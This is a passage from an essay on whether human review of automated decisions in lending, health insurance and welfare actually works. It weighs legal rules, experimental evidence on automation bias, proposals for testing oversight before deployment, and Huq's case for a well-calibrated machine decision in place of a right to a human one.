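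Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers only health insurers' reviews of requests for treatment. Insurers may use software in these reviews, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software also may not base its output solely on data about groups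 of patients.

An older California law, which the patients in the PxDx case rely on, already allowed only clinicians to issue such denials. The newer act specifies in more detail what the clinician must consider, so a doctor who has seen only a diagnosis code will find it hard to argue that he complied. But it sets no minimum time for the review, and denied patients will still struggle to find out what the doctor read.

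### Testing the measures

These laws mostly list what a reviewer needs and leave the organisation to find methods that work. Suppose the bank's officers review 60 proposed refusals a day at 12 minutes each, which takes 12 hours. The table gives rough estimates of the time various measures would add, and the sources of evidence for them.

| Measure | Extra officer time per day | Source of the evidence |
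|---|---|---|
| Recording an answer before seeing the score | 1 hour, at a minute per case | Experiments, some with professionals |
| A forced 30-second wait before the score appears | 30 minutes | Online experiments |
| Explanations of the score | None, and they may save time | Experiments, some with professionals |
| Training on the system's failures | A few days per officer each year | Simulations |
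| A second, independent reviewer | 12 hours | Real breast screening |
| A limit of five cases an hour | None here, but 11 hours in an office that allowed one minute per case | Mostly indirect |
| One planted error for every 20 real cases | 36 minutes, plus the work of inventing them | Laboratory experiments, and routine use at airports |
| Written reasons for agreeing | 2 hours, at two minutes per case | Related experiments on accountability |

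In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several ways of making people think about an AI system's suggestions. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, though they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. A bank might therefore find that its officers dislike these designs, and that the officers who most need them, those who don't enjoy thinking hard, benefit least.

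Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice has another drawback. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who first recorded a provisional reading were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first seems to make people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. That independence benefits an applicant who wants a person's own judgement, but the bank may make more mistakes if its software is more accurate than its officers.

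Explanations can make human decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. But in maze-solving experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. This suggests that the bank should judge an explanation by whether it helps the officer check the score. "Refused because of an unpaid debt from two years ago" gives him something to ask the applicant about, whereas a list of factor weights makes the score look well founded without helping him check it.

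Training seems to work better when people practise on the system's failures. The EDPS cites process-control research in which directly exposing people to failures during training reduced automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan, by contrast, had 20 hours of general instruction on AI and still followed flawed advice. Reviewers' beliefs about what their employer wants can also work against training. In a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals, also described by the EDPS, participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from software designed to reduce bias than from software that wasn't. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

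A second reviewer helps most if they don't know what the first one decided. If each officer misses 20% of the errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of the errors get past both. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, 12% get past both. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. A 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that adding a second reader and a procedure for settling disagreements increased cancer detection and reduced the number of women recalled for further tests. This is good evidence from real work, although the radiologists were checking each other rather than software.

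There is more evidence of what goes wrong without caseload limits than of what happens when an organisation introduces one. Lack of time is also only part of the problem. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses. At the bank, that approach would miss the repaid debt, because the software treats the woman's case as clear.

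Planted errors are meant to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers who searched images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security uses a system that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed. Its routine use shows that the method is practical. Real bombs are so rare that it is much harder to establish whether the system helps screeners find them. The programmers missed silent defects again after a single sound task, which suggests that a bank would have to plant errors often.

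Requiring an officer to write two sentences of reasons, whether or not they agree with the software, means that agreeing saves less effort. The closest evidence is a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A similar instruction made no significant difference to professional pilots, so a bank should test the requirement on a sample of cases before relying on it.

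### Proof before deployment

Ben Green argues that untested oversight makes bad algorithms look legitimate. He proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could introduce the system only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment.

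Suppose a welfare office wants to use a fraud detector that wrongly flags 300 people a year. In a trial on old cases, its officers clear only 60 of those 300. The office would then have to ask for approval of a system that wrongly accuses 240 people a year after human review, rather than promise that an official will check every flag. It might get approval to use the detector for something less harmful, such as deciding who gets a reminder about a missing form.

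Officers in a trial know somebody is watching, and they probably have more time than they will two years later. An approval should therefore expire, or depend on the caseload staying as it was in the trial. A more awkward objection to Green's requirement is that nobody demanded such proof of the old procedure. If officials working alone wrongly accuse 400 people a year, and the new system would lead them to accuse fewer, a long approval process keeps the worse system in place. The requirement would be fairer if the office had to test both procedures.

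Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be careless, biased or too loyal to their employer. He calls building this assumption into an institution "institutionalised distrust". As the EDPS summarises his principles, an organisation should justify using the system, limit or rotate overseers' terms, have several people share decisions, and keep each body's oversight powers narrow. People must be able to challenge the oversight in court. The organisation should also publish how the oversight works, the results of any tests, and whether the overseers themselves rely on AI.

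Publication and access to the courts would probably have mattered most at naviHealth, because outsiders learned about its 1% target only from former staff and internal documents. Rotation would have done little, since each new case manager would have had the same target. It also loses expertise, because an officer who moves on after a year takes his knowledge of the software's weak spots with him. Laux does not expect his principles to remove all risk, and regards them as a framework for arrangements that fit each organisation.

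### The case for a good machine decision

These safeguards cost money, which some critics would rather spend on the software. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq finds that the usual arguments for such a right do not support it in general. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that about 20% of borrowers given a 20% risk of default do default. Huq's standard also covers privacy, equality and due process.

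The objection is persuasive largely because people decide so badly. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases, found that a Colombian applicant in one Miami court had an 88% chance of asylum with one human judge and a 5% chance with another. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York data that an algorithm could have reduced the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime.

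Software can also be easier to challenge than a person. A tester can change one detail in an application, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the answer changes. She cannot have a loan officer decide the same application afresh, and the reasons he gives may not be his real ones. If she finds a fault in the software, the bank can correct it for everyone. In the earlier loan example, an officer who always followed his own view made 200 more mistakes than the software did, and applicants could reasonably ask what they gained from having a person decide.

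A language model can now read the applicant's receipt and talk to her about the debt, without the time pressure of a reviewer who has 399 other people waiting. The argument that only a person can do these things is now much weaker, so the case for a human decision has to rest on something other than what machines can't do.

If the right exists only to correct errors, Huq is largely correct, provided that someone has shown that the software is more accurate and that applicants can change the result by presenting new facts. Both conditions are hard to meet. The algorithm in the Wisconsin bail trial did not meet the first, and a bank can hardly test its software on people it refused. Statistical calibration is not enough either. If 10% of borrowers default, a program that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one.

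In 1990 the European Commission was concerned that people would lose their influence over powerful institutions. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and still argue that payments she missed while in hospital should not count against her. Software could be allowed to make such exceptions, but a person would have to set the limits and answer for its mistakes. On this argument, an applicant who is refused must be able to reach a person with authority over the rule, but an officer need not review every application beforehand.

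Dignity is an even weaker reason to require human review of every decision, because people differ in what they find degrading. Some claimants would hate to have a machine judge them, while others would rather fill in a form than explain their debts or divorce to an official. These differences are a reason to let claimants choose whether a person reviews their case.

Huq's alternative is weakest in addressing the political reason for human decisions. Better calibration would not stop a minister from turning an accurate benefits system against a disfavoured group, whereas hundreds of case officers might resist such an order. This argument applies far more to police, prisons and benefits than to phone contracts. It also holds only if the officers examine their cases, because officers who approve everything unread would carry out the minister's order without noticing it.

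For many commercial decisions, a bank or phone company may therefore serve people better by automating openly and paying for a proper reconsideration when someone asks for one. The objection is much weaker when the state takes away someone's income or liberty. It also doesn't justify rubber-stamping, which gives the applicant a machine's decision without the proof of accuracy or the chance to contest it that Huq's alternative requires.
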